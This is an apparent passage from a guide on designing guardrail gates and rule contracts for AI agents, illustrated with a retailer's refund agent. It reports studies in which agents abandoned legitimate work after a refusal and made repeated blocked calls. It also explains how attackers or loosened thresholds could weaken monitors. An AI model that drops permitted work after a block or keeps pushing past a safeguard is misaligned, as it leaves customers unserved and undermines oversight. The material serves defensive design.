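A wrongful block does much less damage if the conversation continues. In Anthropic's auto mode, each denial comes with an instruction not to work around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands over to a person, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended. Anthropic set this limit to stop an agent that keeps pushing for something the user wouldn't want.

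Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a similar design in *Guardian Agent Bench*. The agent may revise a blocked call up to a set number of times. After that, the gate blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history, including all the feedback. They report that their guardrails recovered 19.9% of failures with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Most of them work at Vectara, whose agent framework is part of the benchmark. Their guardrails also look for malformed, missing and unnecessary calls, so the low false positive rate may not hold for rules about who gets a refund.

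The retailer would need to adapt these limits. Ending the process leaves a customer without an answer, so the refund agent should first open a case for the staff. Three attempts are also too many if the agent repeats the same call and no record has changed. One of the *LEANGUARD* models made 271 blocked calls for only 141 different actions. The gate could hand the case to staff after the second identical denial and keep the higher limit for agents that try something new.

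#### Agents that give up too early

An agent can also take one refusal as a reason to stop working altogether. Dai and Wang (2026) studied this in *AgentGuard* using 100 coding tasks. Each task combined legitimate work with one step meant to tempt the agent into bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a command that doesn't exist. Claude Code, running a small model, did every task three times with 15 guardrails and three times without. Three people reviewed all 600 runs.

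With the guardrails, the share of runs containing abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share in which the agent did everything right rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But in 58 of the 300 guarded runs, the agent refused, skipped or abandoned legitimate work that it could still have done safely. The reviewers found no such cases among the unguarded runs.

Each run was also judged on what the guardrails had changed. In 100 runs, the guardrails prevented bad behaviour without preventing any legitimate work. They prevented some legitimate work in 55 runs, and in 29 of these they also prevented bad behaviour. In those 29, the agent was right to avoid the bad step but wrong to drop the rest of the task.

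AgentGuard's rules are unenforced instructions in the agent's context, so the study shows how agents react to being told no. It doesn't measure wrongful blocks by a real gate. The reviewers could also see which runs had the guardrails.

A correct block can still lower benign utility if the agent then abandons the rest of the request. Suppose a customer asks for a refund to a new card and also wants to know when a replacement lid will arrive. The gate blocks the refund, but the agent apologises and closes the conversation without answering the question about the lid. The remedy is a message that tells the agent what it can still do, such as "R3 blocks this refund. You can still answer the customer's other questions."

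### Changing the contract

Some blocks will remain because a rule is wrong, and the retailer then has to find out which one. A second test in *LEANGUARD* ran agents on business tasks from the DTap benchmark and deliberately gave them no write permission. Completion of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In 1,918 cases, the agents completed the task without the gate but failed with it. In 992 of these, the gate first blocked the same step, registering a patient. Counting which rule first stops each failed task can therefore show which repair matters most.

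#### Observing before enforcing

A new rule can run at first without blocking anything. The gate logs its verdict on each call but lets the call through, and a person checks which of the blocks would have been wrongful. The rule protects nobody during the trial, so this suits a limit on store credit better than a rule against erasing accounts.

The procedure is safer when the retailer is loosening an existing rule, because the old version keeps blocking while the new one only records the calls it would have released. A manager can then review those calls before any money moves.

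Neither version of the test shows how the agent would have reacted to a different verdict. Small samples can also miss wrongful blocks. If a rule flags none of 300 legitimate refunds, its true rate of wrongful blocks could still be about 1%. Account closures may be so rare that the retailer has to write test cases instead of waiting for real ones.

The retailer can also test changes to fixed rules by replaying its old logs. It should first run the old rules on them. *LEANGUARD* did this and reproduced all 7,720 original decisions. If the retailer's old rules don't reproduce the logged decisions, the log lacks some fact that the gate used, and a replay of the new rules would be unreliable too.

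#### Exceptions that end

Some wrongful blocks have a temporary cause. Suppose the retailer changes payment companies, and for three weeks the gate can't read the payment records of older orders. R7 then blocks every refund on those orders. Switching off R7 would unblock those refunds, but it would also let refunds through whenever any other lookup fails.

The permissions in *LEANGUARD*'s DTap policies are a good model for something narrower. Each one names who may act, on which record, with which operation and destination, up to what amount, and for how long. An action has to match all of this exactly, and wildcards aren't allowed. The retailer's exception could look like this:

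- **Exception E1 to R7.** For `issue_refund` only, on orders paid through the old payment company.
- **Permits.** A manager may approve a refund of up to $200 after checking the card in the old company's export file.
- **Owner.** The head of payments.
- **Ends.** 30 November 2026.

When the exception expires, R7 applies again automatically. The owner can ask for an extension but has to give a reason. Without an owner, nobody can say later whether the exception is still necessary, and people tend to leave exceptions in place because removing them might break something.

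Every exception or rule change creates a new version of the contract. The explanation records already include the contract version, so an auditor can judge a refund by the rules in force at the time. If a change goes wrong, the retailer can return to the previous version immediately.

### One repair: the reissued card

R3 requires a refund to go to the card that paid for the order. A customer bought a kettle with card 4417, lost the card, and received card 8820 from the bank as a replacement. Suppose the payment company rejects refunds to the old number. The agent proposes refunding $64 to card 8820, and R3 blocks it. The suggestion to use the original payment method doesn't help, because a refund to card 4417 would satisfy the rules but the payment company would reject it.

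The retailer could drop R3, but then anyone who gets into a customer's account could redirect refunds. Allowing any card saved in the account has the same weakness, because the intruder can save a new one. The rule needs a condition that neither the customer nor the agent can make true themselves.

Dai and Wang's guardrail format is useful here because it has separate fields for the exception and for what the agent should do instead.

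| Field | R3 in version 1 | R3 in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When | The agent proposes a refund | The same |
| Do not | Send it to any card except the one that paid | The same |
| Unless | (empty) | The payment company's records show that the paying card is closed and name this card as its replacement |
| Instead | (empty) | Offer the paying card if it is still open, or open a case for the staff |
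| Apply at | Before `issue_refund` | The same |

As R7 requires, the gate reads the replacement record itself. The new version must allow the $64 refund to card 8820 when that record exists, and it must still allow refunds to a paying card that is open. It must stop all of the following:

| Proposed refund | Required verdict |
|---|---|
| $64 to 8820. The customer says the bank reissued the card, but there is no replacement record. | Block (R3) |
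| $64 to 8820, which someone added to the customer's account this morning. There is no replacement record. | Block (R3) |
| $64 to 8820. A note on the order says it replaces 4417, but the payment company has no such record. | Block (R3) |
| $64 to 8820, which is the recorded replacement for a different card. | Block (R3) |
| $64 to 8820, while 4417 is still open. | Block (R3) |
| $64 to 8820. The search for a replacement record times out. | Block (R7) |
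| $64 to 8820, a valid replacement, but the customer confirmed 4417. | Block (R2) |
| $900 to 8820, a valid replacement, for a $900 order. | Hold for a manager (R5) |

The retailer should also run both versions on its old refunds and list every call where their results differ. Each of those calls should involve a closed card and its recorded replacement. If any other call is on the list, the new wording allows something the retailer did not mean to allow.

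Version 2 still blocks a customer whose card the bank has replaced twice, because the record for 4417 lists only the first replacement, 8820. The retailer could make the gate follow the chain of replacements, or have staff handle these customers until the log shows how many there are.

### Who may loosen a rule

In the card repair, a person noticed the problem, wrote the change and tested it. A company with thousands of blocks a day might prefer software that loosens a rule automatically when it seems too strict. Marín and Chaudhary's tighten-only controller rules this out, so that an attacker can't bring the loosening about. Their gate measures how far an agent's recent behaviour has drifted from its usual pattern. If d is the drift and τ is the most the gate tolerates, the remaining safety margin is

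`(τ − d) / τ`

With a drift of 0.4 and a limit of 0.5, the margin is 20%. If the software raises the limit to 0.8, the margin becomes 50%, so the system looks healthier even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

The refund desk has the same weakness. Fraudsters could send hundreds of requests for refunds to new cards. R3 would block them all, and software that treats many blocks as a sign that a rule is too strict would relax R3 during the attack.

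Marín and Chaudhary are also wary of emergency overrides for staff, since someone who stole the right password could loosen the defences while they still appear to be on. But when the controller becomes too strict, an operator has to loosen it from outside. The design therefore moves the power to loosen rules to a person, whose login and judgment now need protecting.

Marín and Chaudhary's system is less one-sided than the argument suggests. Another part of it learns which of seven or eight limits works best, and can presumably select a looser one. That part scores a false alarm at −2 and a missed anomaly at −1. Marín and Chaudhary call this weighting conservative, but it penalizes excessive blocking more than insufficient blocking.

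In Agent Behavioral Contracts, the contract tolerates a broken soft rule for a few steps. Recovery, as Bhardwaj and colleagues define it, corrects what the agent did, for example by sending a forgotten reference number. It applies only to soft rules and doesn't automatically relax the contract, because the rule and the tolerance, which someone set in advance, both stay the same.

The main risk in that design is putting a rule in the wrong group. If someone listed R3 as a soft rule, the agent could send a payment to a stranger's card and have time to correct it, but by then the money might be gone. Corrective actions can be tool calls too, so they should pass through the gate like any others.

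For the retailer, Marín and Chaudhary's argument against automatic loosening is convincing even without tests, because the attack on R3 is easy to imagine. It is less convincing as a reason to leave automatic tightening in place indefinitely. If software lowers the $200 limit during a suspected fraud, the lower limit should be reviewed after a day or two, or honest customers will still be held to it after the attack has ended.

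Software can still help by listing the rules with the most wrongful blocks and drafting narrower versions. The contract's owner should make the decision, and a second person should check the tests. A manager with an angry customer on the phone can approve a $900 refund under R5, but shouldn't be able to change R3 during the call.
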